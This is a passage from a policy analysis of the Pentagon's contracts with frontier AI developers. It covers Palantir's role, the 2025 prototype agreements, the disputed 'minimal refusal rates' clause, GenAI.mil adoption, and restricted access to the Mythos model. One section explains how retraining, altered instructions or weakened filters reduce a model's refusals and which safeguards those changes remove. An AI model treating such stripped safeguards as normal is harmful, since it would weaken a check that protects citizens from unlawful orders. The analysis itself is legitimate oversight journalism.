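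Vincent reported that Claude was the first frontier model inside Maven, and that by September 2026 Maven's users had ChatGPT and Grok instead. The maps, data connections and working habits stayed in place when the models changed, which suggests that Palantir has a stronger hold on the military than any developer whose models it carries. Toh and Mullins argue that because the military mostly rents its AI, it has limited ability to oversee the models and data behind its decisions. They want the government to rebuild its own expertise, especially in managing the data.

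Palantir is probably the company the military would find hardest to replace, but it also seems to be one of the least likely to refuse the military anything, which may be proper in a contractor. Karp told Mathews that the Pentagon should have "wide license" to use AI products because America's adversaries will build and use them anyway. He favored limits on domestic agencies and suggested that technology companies agree on them together. He also said that the Pentagon had no plans to use the products domestically, but a supplier's assurance about its customer's plans is a weak safeguard.

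### What the other partnerships delivered

Anthropic's partnership with Palantir has the clearest record of delivery. When Anthropic publicized its Pentagon agreement in 2025, it described Claude as part of "mission workflows on classified networks", and the court record confirms that agencies were using it. In their partnership announcement, the companies had promised to help officials with large datasets, document review and urgent decisions "while preserving their decision-making authorities". Within sixteen months, the military was using Claude in a targeting system during a war. The announcement wasn't false, but nobody could have judged from it how closely Claude would be involved in combat.

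OpenAI's first big defense partnership was more tentative. In December 2024 it joined Anduril, a defense technology company that makes drones and the Lattice command software, to help protect troops from drone attacks. The companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's records of drone threats and then "explore" how the models could combine urgent data and reduce the burden on operators. They named no product or delivery date. Focusing on drone defense probably made the deal easier to reconcile with OpenAI's ban on weapons, although Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) noted that the companies aimed to respond to threats as well as detect them.

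Anduril later won an Army competition for software that aims weapons at drones (Ames, 2025, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*). The win may not have resulted from the partnership, because Anduril had its own software long before it worked with OpenAI, and the award alone doesn't show that OpenAI's models are in the winning system.

Meta's partnerships give it even less control than Anthropic has. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* lists Meta's fourteen partners, including arms makers such as Lockheed Martin, consultancies such as Deloitte and cloud companies such as Microsoft. Because Llama is open-weight, the partners can modify it and run it wherever they have approval, without sending Meta anything. Scale AI, for example, built Defense Llama, a version for planning operations. Meta also agreed with Anduril in May 2025 to develop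 augmented-reality headsets for soldiers, but that deal has little to do with access to frontier models.

Scale AI became an intermediary itself through Thunderforge, a prototype that uses AI agents to help military staff plan campaigns and run war games. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, chose Scale to lead the project in March 2025. Scale planned to combine its tools with Anduril's Lattice and language models supplied through Microsoft, starting at the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Thunderforge would bring language models into decisions about whole campaigns as well as single targets. But the award was for a prototype and does not prove that commanders came to rely on the result.

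Announcements of these partnerships are a poor guide to how closely tied AI developers and the military have become. Of these deals, only the one that put Claude in Palantir's software has a public record of extensive operational use, and the Pentagon has since ended that use.

### People on both sides

Companies and governments can also grow closer by exchanging people. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, a few months after retiring as head of the NSA and Cyber Command. Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology and national security in President Biden's White House, to lead its national security policy. Michael Kratsios moved from government to industry and back. He was the Pentagon's acting under secretary for research and engineering, the post Emil Michael now holds, before becoming an executive at Scale AI. In 2025 he returned to government as President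 Trump's science adviser.

Such moves are weak evidence of fusion. Arms makers have hired retired generals for generations, and a company that is new to defense work needs people who understand it. The moves help the two sides see problems in the same way and may make officials more lenient toward companies they hope to join, but the same would be true of any large defense supplier.

On June 13, 2025, the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The Army wanted them as part-time advisers to help it adopt new technology faster. Unlike Nakasone,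 they could hold military and industry roles at the same time.

Critics objected that the executives had a conflict of interest, since the Army would be taking advice from people whose companies sold to it or hoped to. Sankar, for example, had spoken for Palantir when it announced the Claude partnership, and Bosworth ran the Meta division developing the soldiers' headsets. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement came the same summer, although a deal of that size was presumably well under way before Weil joined the Army.

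Army officials replied that the four would not work on projects involving their employers, and that a firewall would stop them from sharing information or joining projects that could enrich themselves or their companies. If the Army enforces those rules, they should prevent the crudest abuse, in which an executive steers a contract to his own firm. They do much less to prevent conflicts of interest in general advice. An officer who persuades the Army that it needs far more AI helps every company that sells it, including his own, even if he has no role in any contract.

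## What did the 2025 Pentagon contracts commit each side to?

On June 16, 2025, CDAO made the first of its four large awards to OpenAI, three days after the Army commissioned the company's chief product officer. The Department of Defense's daily list of large contracts, *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), puts the award's value at $200 million. OpenAI would develop prototype AI for national security problems in "both warfighting and enterprise domains", where enterprise means the Pentagon's office work.

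Anthropic, Google and xAI followed on July 14. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) describes their awards in almost the same words and gives the same value for each. It lists AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco rather than xAI, the name in CDAO's announcement of the same day.

The official notices gave July 2026 as the expected completion date for all this work, but Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years. Contract data that the company HigherGov republishes supports Anthropic's description. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* gives an end date of July 14, 2027 for Anthropic's agreement, and *HQ08832590015* gives the same date for xAI's. *HQ08832590013* also shows a two-year term for Google's. OpenAI's agreement was originally due to end after one year, but an amendment later added a second.

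CDAO wanted the companies to build "agentic AI workflows", in which software carries out a series of steps as well as answering questions. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* gave the example of an agent that books a hotel with your credit card, where generative AI would only suggest an itinerary. The companies were vague about what they would deliver. Kelly (2025), in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, listed what the Pentagon "may deploy", including Google's specialized AI chips, its Agentspace software for running agents, and its American data centers.

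Little is public about what the prototypes did. According to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the Pentagon used Anthropic's technology under the agreement to analyze imagery and other intelligence data, separately from its use of Claude through Palantir. The other three companies' models were not yet on classified systems in early March 2026.

### A contract outside the usual rulebook

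All four deals are other transaction agreements. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes the prototype version as a flexible but legally binding way to fund new technology without all the regulations that come with a traditional contract. Most of those regulations are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs how agencies run competitions, check prices and manage suppliers. Prototype agreements are entirely exempt from it. When Washington Headquarters Services, a Pentagon purchasing office, used the same law to seek proposals for a robotic platform in orbit, it told bidders that neither the regulation nor any of its supplements would apply.

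Congress allows this because many technology companies would rather not sell to the government than follow all of its contracting rules. An agency can meet the law's main condition by giving a significant role to a company that does little traditional defense work. According to HigherGov's data, CDAO used this route for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

The exemption gives both sides more room to negotiate. A standard contract includes many mandatory clauses on data, intellectual property and audits. In an other transaction agreement, the parties write most of these terms themselves. The agreed text therefore matters more than in an ordinary purchase, and outsiders who can't read it can't infer those terms from standard clauses.

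If an agency chose a company competitively and the company completes its prototype successfully, the agency can also give it a much larger production contract without another competition. HigherGov lists the awards as competed, so all four companies could in principle qualify.

The Pentagon also uses this shortcut for routine purchases. On the day of OpenAI's award, the Navy gave the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton a contract worth up to $96 million to install and maintain wireless networks for civilian mariners. The Department of Defense listed it as a sole-source purchase that followed a prototype project under an "other transaction" agreement. Work could begin before the two sides had settled the final terms.

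In February 2026, the Pentagon amended its prototype agreement with OpenAI so that it could use the company's services on classified networks. In May, it announced classified-network agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI's new parent SpaceX but not Anthropic, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon was therefore extending its use of commercial AI to its most sensitive systems before the original prototype period ended. It had also launched GenAI.mil, a commercial AI platform for all its staff, in December 2025, and within five months it reported that more than 1.3 million employees had used the platform.

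### About two million dollars each

The $200 million in each agreement is a contract ceiling, the most the Pentagon may spend. It obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998 per company, which comes to just under $8 million for all four, or one percent of the $800 million in the headlines. Breaking Defense reported in July 2025 that the Pentagon would spend the full amount only if CDAO exercised every option, which was not guaranteed.

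HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, last updated on March 31, 2026, shows that the government extended OpenAI's one-year agreement by a year and raised its potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. Total obligations were still about $2 million, a month after OpenAI had agreed to put its models on classified networks. The original schedule had given some reason to expect the money sooner. When OpenAI won the award, Breaking Defense (2025) contrasted its one-year term with other big Pentagon technology contracts, whose huge advertised sums can be spread over as long as a decade. For Anthropic and xAI, HigherGov's figures date from August 2025 and show only the original sum.

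It's hard to believe that the Pentagon got classified access to a frontier model for an extra dollar. It may be paying through other contracts, such as those with cloud companies, or from classified budgets. OpenAI may also have accepted very little money to get established with a huge customer. Or the database may be out of date.

There was at least one other payment. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* shows that in October 2025 U.S. Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare headquarters, agreed to pay OpenAI $3.5 million for a year of "AI platform training", more than the Pentagon had visibly committed under the $200 million agreement. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency*, called it OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government and found that viewing the disclosure required a government login. The published sums are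 best treated as a minimum.

It is normal, however, for the government to commit only a tiny amount at the start of a contract with a large ceiling. The list that includes OpenAI's award also has a contract worth up to $2.18 billion to replace the avionics in Air Force training aircraft, for which the government committed $8.8 million at the start, or 0.4 percent. On the July 14 list, the Air Force committed just $15,000 at the start of a contract worth up to $464 million to maintain an air base in Oklahoma.

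So the ceilings show how far officials could expand the work without renegotiating the limit, but very little about what the companies earned. The Pentagon probably committed far less than the four awards' combined ceiling of $800 million. Financially, either side could have left at little cost, as we would expect if the contracts were routine procurement. The developers' obligations were harder to judge until the contracts came out.

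### What the two sides agreed to tell each other

In September 2026 Biddle reported on contract documents that The Intercept had obtained with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which put them online. The documents cover the four 2025 agreements and later amendments. The agreements' stated purpose is to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", which includes practically anything a military would want from AI.

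Besides ordering prototypes, all four contracts contain an "information sharing" provision under which the companies and the Pentagon exchange knowledge as well as software.

The Pentagon can give the companies datasets for testing models on military tasks, brief them on its missions and the threats it faces, and tell them its plans for adopting AI. The wording permits these disclosures without requiring all of them, so it is unclear how much the companies have learned. But CDAO said in July 2025 that it wanted the awards to help developers understand national security needs, so the provision was presumably more than a formality.

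The companies agreed to give the Pentagon access to their best language models and to brief officials on how those models perform, how customers use them and where the technology is heading. Google also agreed to tell the Pentagon about the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries" and to lead seminars on using AI responsibly. Some of the briefings would be classified. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join Pentagon staff in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how they would handle a hypothetical crisis.

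These exchanges were supposed to improve the products. The contracts refer to the "iterative refinement" of models for problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The military would explain what it needed, the developer would adjust the model, and the military would try it again. A useful military prototype probably couldn't be built without a similar process.

The companies' role in strategy is more troubling, because they are advising the Pentagon on how much of their own product to use, and where. All four agreed to give feedback on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting frontier AI, and under its agreement Google will "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI and AI". The Army at least promised to keep its commissioned technology executives away from projects involving their employers, whereas under these contracts the employers themselves give the advice.

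The Pentagon still has a reasonable case for asking the developers for advice, because they know what their next models will be able to do and officials would otherwise have to guess. Officials can also compare the advice of four competitors, which should expose a company that exaggerates how good its own model is. The comparison won't expose a bias that all four share, and all four benefit if the Pentagon decides that it needs more AI.

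The companies also agreed to hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they would predict the dangers of upcoming models. According to the contracts, this would help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Biddle that letting companies report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic processes". She thinks developers' forecasts have offered little evidence and favored risks that serve their interests, such as an AI arms race. She wants independent experts to assess the risks.

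Khlaaf is right about the conflict of interest, although it could distort the forecasts in either direction. A developer might exaggerate the danger of foreign AI to sell more of its own, or play down a flaw that would lose it a sale. But outside experts can't assess an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access, so the Pentagon would be foolish not to ask the companies. The forecasts become dangerous if officials rely on them instead of doing their own tests.

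Experts already had that worry when the awards were new. For *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, DefenseScoop asked CDAO how it had vetted the four models. An official replied that the department would assess their risks during the prototyping, and declined to elaborate. Khlaaf noted that proper testing usually takes much longer than the awards had taken, and that the Pentagon had recently halved its operational testing office. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI center, was less alarmed. He was happy for officials to experiment, but wanted them to test the models thoroughly before relying on them in operations, and to say publicly that they would.

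Shanahan also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behavior. He said the government could do far more with the weights than with ordinary access. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share them. The other three companies did not respond. The Pentagon runs its own tests on new Claude models, so it at least does not depend entirely on what Anthropic tells it.

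### Engineers at the commands

Later versions of the agreements added items for the companies to deliver, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. In the most revealing amendment, signed on February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to classified use.

Under this amendment, OpenAI will place engineers with the military to help government employees install and use its AI. Biddle quotes a clause under which they "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including combatant commands and the units that the Army, Navy and other services assign to them. The clause allows such postings, but there is no public count of how many engineers have gone or where.

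OpenAI presents the arrangement as a safeguard. In its account of the agreement, it said that its engineers would have security clearances and that cleared safety and alignment researchers, who study how to make models behave as intended, would be "in the loop". This could help because an engineer in a command headquarters can see much more of how the military uses a model than Anthropic could when it had to learn secondhand how Claude was used on classified networks.

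It is a limited safeguard, though. A cleared engineer who saw the military misuse a model could complain to officials or to cleared colleagues, but would risk prosecution for making classified details public. The people who volunteer for such postings will also tend to be those most comfortable with military work, so they are much less likely to object than the Google engineers who opposed Project Maven, even if objectors are needed just as much.

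The amendment also has a section titled "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The section might give OpenAI the right to monitor how the military uses its models, or it might only describe how the military supervises the system. A right to monitor would be the best evidence that OpenAI can hold the Pentagon to its limits, but without the text the public has to take the company's word for it.

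Biddle found no such section in the documents for Google and xAI. It may well be in their agreements for classified networks, which the government had not yet released when he wrote, so its absence doesn't show that those companies settled for less.

### What the public still can't read

The Intercept's lawsuit has produced a very uneven record. OpenAI is the only developer whose agreement for classified networks is even partly public.

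| Developer | What the government had released by September 2026 | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its 2025 agreement, later amendments and the February 27 amendment for classified networks | The "System Oversight" text, the February 27 text on custom "Mission Models", and the final version of an earlier amendment |
| Google | Paperwork from its 2025 agreement | Its agreement for classified networks |
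| xAI | Paperwork from its 2025 agreement | Its agreement for classified networks |
| Anthropic | Paperwork from its 2025 agreement | The redacted passages; it refused to sign an agreement for classified networks on the Pentagon's terms |

Google has confirmed that its classified agreement exists but has not discussed the details, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*.

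Even the released pages need some caution. The missing OpenAI amendment is labeled P00003. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the government supplied a version with a clause about "minimal refusal rates", which OpenAI says it rejected. A government lawyer first confirmed that this version was the signed contract. Hours later the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard that, and days later said that it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow at an unspecified time.

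The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of the pages it received carried a draft label. If the release included one draft, it could have included others. The evidence for the information-sharing provision is stronger than for any clause that appears in only one document, because the provision appears in all four agreements and fits what CDAO said publicly in 2025.

Some members of Congress were no better informed. In a July 2026 letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, complained that the department had disclosed only that the May agreements allow "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She asked for the full text of the agreements with all eight companies, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February. Warren is a fierce critic of the administration, and her complaint doesn't prove that the Pentagon told nobody in Congress. But a senator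 should not have to ask for basic facts such as whether all eight companies agreed to the same terms.

### Is this more than a software sale?

Sophia Goodfriend, the Cambridge researcher, thinks the documents show that developers and their staff are "far more closely integrated" into military AI than people had understood. To her, this casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on the military. Khlaaf told The Intercept that private corporations are gaining power over decisions in war that properly belong to states. The two concerns are nearly opposite, since Goodfriend's is closer to fusion and Khlaaf's to supplier leverage.

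The phrase "autonomous systems" in the contracts doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI agreed to build an autonomous weapon. The contract language gives it only as an example of an area where models might help, and the phrase also covers a program that sorts supply requests without supervision. Goodfriend's argument is therefore weaker than it sounds when she points out that both companies defended "red lines" on autonomous weapons after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems".

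A defender of the contracts could also reply that advice, training and on-site engineers come with almost any complicated product. When OpenAI (2025) launched its public-sector business, it offered government customers in general hands-on support and early insight into its plans. The Pentagon's purchases are a better test of this reply, and the list that announced OpenAI's award includes two useful comparisons.

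The first is a $32 million contract for QSA, a North Carolina company, to provide "Global System Support engineers" to U.S. Special Operations Command until 2030. The engineers will work inside and outside the continental United States. Nobody would call this a merger of state and corporate power, so on this evidence, the clause about OpenAI's engineers is ordinary.

In the second notice, the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees the Pentagon's suppliers, was paying Echelon Services, a small Virginia firm, to help carry out its data strategy. The $23 million contract included management consulting and support for AI applications. The notices show that these general kinds of work are common and that the Pentagon routinely pays outsiders for advice about AI. But each notice is only a paragraph long, so they can't show whether the full contracts contain anything like the information-sharing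 provision.

The notice for Echelon describes a firm selling its advice and labor, with no mention of an AI model of its own. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, by contrast, advise the Pentagon on adopting the technology they make. Ordinary federal contracting rules can bar a company that helps an agency decide what to buy from competing to supply it, with some exceptions, including for firms that do development work. But prototype agreements are exempt from the regulation that contains those rules. The Pentagon could still have written similar protections into the four contracts, and they may be in the redacted passages.

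This part of the contracts goes furthest beyond a software sale. The four developers may learn the Pentagon's plans for AI before their competitors, and they can help shape them. That would make it harder for a newcomer to compete and gradually make the Pentagon more dependent on a few firms. So far the advantage doesn't seem to have closed the market. The May 2026 agreements with eight companies included Reflection, a startup that had not yet publicly released an AI model when Warren wrote her letter, but not Anthropic, which had received the same briefings as the other three developers.

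## Does the government get AI models that others cannot have?

A "government version" of an AI model is usually the public's model running on a secure network. Sometimes the developer has altered the model for government users, which can change which requests it refuses. Agencies rarely get a more capable model that the public can't use at all. If they had much better AI than everyone else, they would have the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count among the dangers of advanced AI. The 2025 contracts promised the Pentagon briefings on the developers' future models, and later paperwork for OpenAI's agreement lists custom "Mission Models" for national security.

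### What each company sells

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025), agencies could use the product to run GPT-4o, the company's flagship model at the time, in their own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud under the usual usage policies. This gave them control over their data and, OpenAI hoped, faster approval to use the system for sensitive work. In June 2025, the company put ChatGPT Gov and its other public-sector work under one brand, OpenAI for Government. It still offered mostly its ordinary models in secure settings, but it also promised custom models for national security "on a limited basis".

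Gemini for Government is also mostly a package of tools around the model. Google Cloud describes it as a platform that combines enterprise search, image and video generation, the NotebookLM research tool, and agents that employees can use as they are or build themselves. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, calls the Pentagon's copy a "special version of Gemini", but the difference he mentions is that it is cleared for sensitive unclassified information.

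Through Grok for Government, xAI (2025) offered agencies its commercial Grok 4 model and search tools in July 2025, along with custom models for particular national security and science customers. xAI's *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025) added a promise of "government-optimized foundation models" for classified operations, without explaining what the company would optimize. Pentagon users would also get "unique access to real-time global insights" from X, Musk's social network, which is an advantage in data rather than in the model. A live feed of people's posts is useful for monitoring them, though this one could be little more than a convenient search tool.

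Claude Gov is the clearest example of an altered model. When Anthropic announced it in June 2025, agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using it, and access was limited to people working in classified environments. Anthropic said the models were better at understanding intelligence documents, cybersecurity data, and the languages and dialects that matter to national security, and that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". It also said they had gone through the same safety tests as its other models. A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that the models could run in top secret environments (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025). These changes fit the model to a particular job, and Anthropic did not present Claude Gov as more intelligent than the Claude that anyone could buy.

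### Nearly free for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies got the ordinary products at almost no cost. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, arranged the deals in August 2025. FedScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models for $1 per agency for a year. GSA (2025) then announced Gemini for Government at $0.47 per agency, in an offer valid through 2026. These prices were the same regardless of an agency's size.

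FedScoop's sources thought the companies had set these prices to speed up adoption and push officials to approve the tools sooner. Software firms often discount heavily to win customers who may later find it inconvenient to switch, so this looks like routine procurement, though the price is extreme. OpenAI's *AI that meets the needs of government* advertises a later, multiyear offer that also covers state, local and tribal governments. The offer waives the standard license fee of $15 per user per month and halves usage charges, so OpenAI would still earn money from agencies that use its models heavily.

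### How to make a model refuse less

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests by giving it many example requests and rewarding it for declining the dangerous ones. This training changes the model's weights, so the tendency to refuse is part of the model itself. Whoever runs the model can also add standing instructions at the start of every conversation and use filters, separate programs that scan prompts and answers and block any they flag.

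A developer that wants fewer refusals can train the model further on examples where helping is the right response, such as a request to summarize a classified report on a missile. It can also write instructions explaining that the users are cleared analysts with lawful reasons for asking, or make a filter less sensitive.

The method affects who is in control. Whoever runs the software can rewrite the instructions or switch off a filter, and on a classified network that may be a contractor or the military. Further training requires the weights, so the customer of a closed model has to ask the developer. Training is also less precise, because teaching a model to help with one sort of request can unintentionally make it more compliant in other areas. The monitor that comes with Claude Gov can't block anything, so Claude Gov's remaining refusals depend on the model and its instructions.

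### Would fewer refusals remove a check?

An official who wants a list of peaceful protesters to arrest currently needs analysts to compile it, and any of them might refuse or tell a reporter. If a model compiles the list, only the model can refuse at that step. Its refusal settings therefore matter even to people who don't use the software.

Still, there is a good case for fewer refusals. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, it declined. Refusing a member of the public is sensible, but the same refusal makes the model useless to an officer planning a lawful strike. An analyst studying a captured bomb or a foreign hacking tool has the same problem. Unpredictable refusals can also waste time in an emergency. And the officer using the model already answers to commanders and military lawyers. The Intercept concluded that any military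 would need much looser safeguards for a model to be useful in spying or targeting.

The two sides are partly talking about different refusals. Models tend to refuse requests about dangerous subjects, such as explosives or hacking, but an unlawful order need not mention one. A request to match phone numbers against the guest list of a political meeting and rank the guests by influence looks like office work. A developer could therefore remove many refusals about weapons without making the model easier to misuse against citizens. It could also separately train the model to decline requests that look plainly illegal.

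Even that training would be an unreliable check. A model may see only part of an operation and be unable to tell whether a court has approved it. The user can also reword the request, split it into harmless-looking pieces or try a competitor's model. For now, then, making military models refuse less would remove only a weak safeguard. The loss would be much greater if models took over work that now requires the cooperation of many people.

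It matters which refusals a developer removes. A contractual request for as few refusals as possible doesn't distinguish between refusing a legitimate question about missiles and refusing an illegal order. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that such a request probably means "little or no safeguards on the model being used".

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon asked OpenAI for such a model in contract amendment P00003, a version of which the government released to The Intercept. The amendment required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security problems. It defined these as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". The released version did not list the problems or the kinds of request the models should stop refusing.

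A separate document that OpenAI and the government both signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of contract modification P00003. Both now deny that the released text is the version OpenAI accepted. The Justice Department attorney representing the Pentagon first confirmed that it was, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI.

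Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the under secretary for research and engineering, then contacted The Intercept. He suggested that the document might be a draft, but said he wasn't sure what it was or why the government had released it. He promised a full account of the mistake and said he would look into sharing the correct contract, then stopped answering the outlet's questions. The attorney later promised to provide the correct version but gave no definite date.

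OpenAI's denial was much firmer. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that it had "never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates.'" He said the Pentagon proposed the wording in an early draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. OpenAI did not provide the full contract either. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That denial is narrower, because an amendment that has since been replaced might not count as active.

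OpenAI is probably telling the truth. The lawsuit may yet make the signed document public, so a flat denial would be reckless if it were false. The attorney could also have confirmed the file without comparing it with the signed copy. However, Biddle mentions two documents containing the request, so if both were drafts, the government released more than one by mistake. Publishing the signed text would be the easiest way to settle the matter, but the government had not done so when The Intercept reported the dispute in September 2026.

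The February 27 amendment still has a section on Mission Models, but the government blacked out the text. Even if the section does not include a promise of minimal refusals, we would not know how often OpenAI's military models refuse, because OpenAI could have rejected that promise and still trained a model that rarely refuses.

If OpenAI's account is right, the episode looks more like routine procurement than state command. A customer asked for a feature, the supplier declined to promise it, and the two later signed a bigger deal. But OpenAI also let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, which may have mattered more to officials than a line about refusals. The request itself fits the danger of openly loyal AI fairly well. Whoever drafted it probably just wanted software that worked, but the wording would have discouraged OpenAI from keeping any refusals, including useful ones.

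### What most Pentagon staff use

Pentagon employees have GenAI.mil, a platform of commercial models that handles only unclassified work, but few will ever use Claude Gov or a Mission Model. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when President Trump's second term began. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes him as calling their models "homebrew", built by the Air Force Research Laboratory and others.

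The War Department (2025) launched GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, with Gemini for Government as its first product. Defense Secretary Hegseth told every member of the department to log in, learn it and start using it immediately. The launch was abrupt, and according to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, people in one senior Army official's office wondered whether they had been hacked when a message reading "I want YOU to use AI" popped up on government computers.

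The official announcement promised free training, but more than a week later users told DefenseScoop that they had seen no formal training or comprehensive guide. A defense official said people were "furious" that the site could do less than NIPRGPT, an older system that the military was retiring. An official also called Gemini's default use of stored web pages "catastrophic for accuracy". The Pentagon had advertised Gemini's use of Google Search as a way to reduce errors. It may well do that for general questions, but it's a poor default for documents that must rest on approved sources. Others were pleased, including an infantry corporal who used the site to write standard operating procedures for his company and said the AI had covered things he hadn't thought of.

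Usage grew quickly, though the published figures conflict. DefenseScoop reported 1.1 million unique users by early February 2026. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, gave 1.5 million *daily* users in June. At the end of August, the Department of War counted just over 1.7 million unique users since the launch. Mazol repeated that total in September and said about half a million people seemed to be using generative AI nearly every day, so the June figure was probably a mislabeled running total. The same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a senior official's claim of that weekly figure, which can't be right unless the 1.7 million total was out of date. Half a million regular users is the most useful estimate, since the totals would include many people who logged in only once because of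 the defense secretary's order.

On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to its site for AI tools. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that this followed months of security testing. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the military version of ChatGPT keeps users' data inside its own environment and doesn't use it to train models. It also cited a person familiar with the work at OpenAI, who said that most military work is unclassified and much of it is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. The Pentagon had planned to offer Claude on the site too, but dropped it after its dispute with Anthropic.

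These users were not getting better AI than the public. Vincent reported that ChatGPT Mil started with GPT-5.4 Terra, while OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Terra was due "soon". The surrounding software limited them more. One official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home as in four hours on government systems. The official couldn't connect GenAI.mil to other programs, use it inside an email inbox or build agents. The last complaint is odd, because the Pentagon had said that staff had created 100,000 agents on the site. Perhaps the official wanted agents that can act in other software, or perhaps the tools were not reaching everyone.

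The Pentagon also plans to put frontier models on its secret and top secret networks, and into special access programs, which restrict information even among people with clearances. A shortage of computing power may slow this down. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the conference Harper covered that the rush to put AI into everything "scares me", mainly because there isn't enough capacity to run it. He wanted staff to use models no bigger than the job requires.

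### Models withheld from the public

Mythos is the best-known case of a model that the government could use and the public couldn't. Anthropic withheld the first version from general release in April 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to selected organizations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems before others had similar tools. The government was therefore one of several privileged users. Limiting access this way protects important infrastructure, but it also lets a private company decide who else can defend themselves.

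President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that offers the government a larger role in these choices. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that the order asks developers for 30 days of early access to their most capable models but creates no licensing requirement. A draft had asked for 90 days. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the 30 days come before a model goes to "other trusted partners", who may get it before the public does. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to qualify, after consulting other officials.

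The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that developers may also work with the government to select the trusted partners. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had voluntary agreements to test models for national security risks before release. Insurance Journal (2026) lists Google, Microsoft and xAI among the participants.

Early access for testing is different from early access for use. Officials need to see a dangerous model before it spreads so they can prepare for it, and the order provides for limits on how the government uses and discloses what it receives. Early testing also gives a public body some ability to check a developer's claims. The NSA's role is harder to accept, because hacking is part of its job. If its testers used a new model to find a flaw in widely used software, the NSA could be tempted to exploit the flaw instead of reporting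 it, and that advantage could last much longer than 30 days. Officials who help choose the trusted partners could also favor friendly companies. Developers are free to decline under the order, so on paper it falls well short of state command.

The NSA appears to have gone beyond testing Mythos. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relayed a report that the agency was using the model for offensive cyber operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working there. When Anthropic made exceptions to its usage policy for intelligence agencies in 2024, it kept its ban on malicious hacking. If the report is correct, the NSA's terms either allow more than those exceptions did or don't treat an authorized attack as malicious.

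The government has also used Mythos for defense. A US official said the model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during an authorized test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). A model that can do this is valuable to whoever has it first, and is much more relevant to concentrated power than a chatbot that handles routine paperwork.

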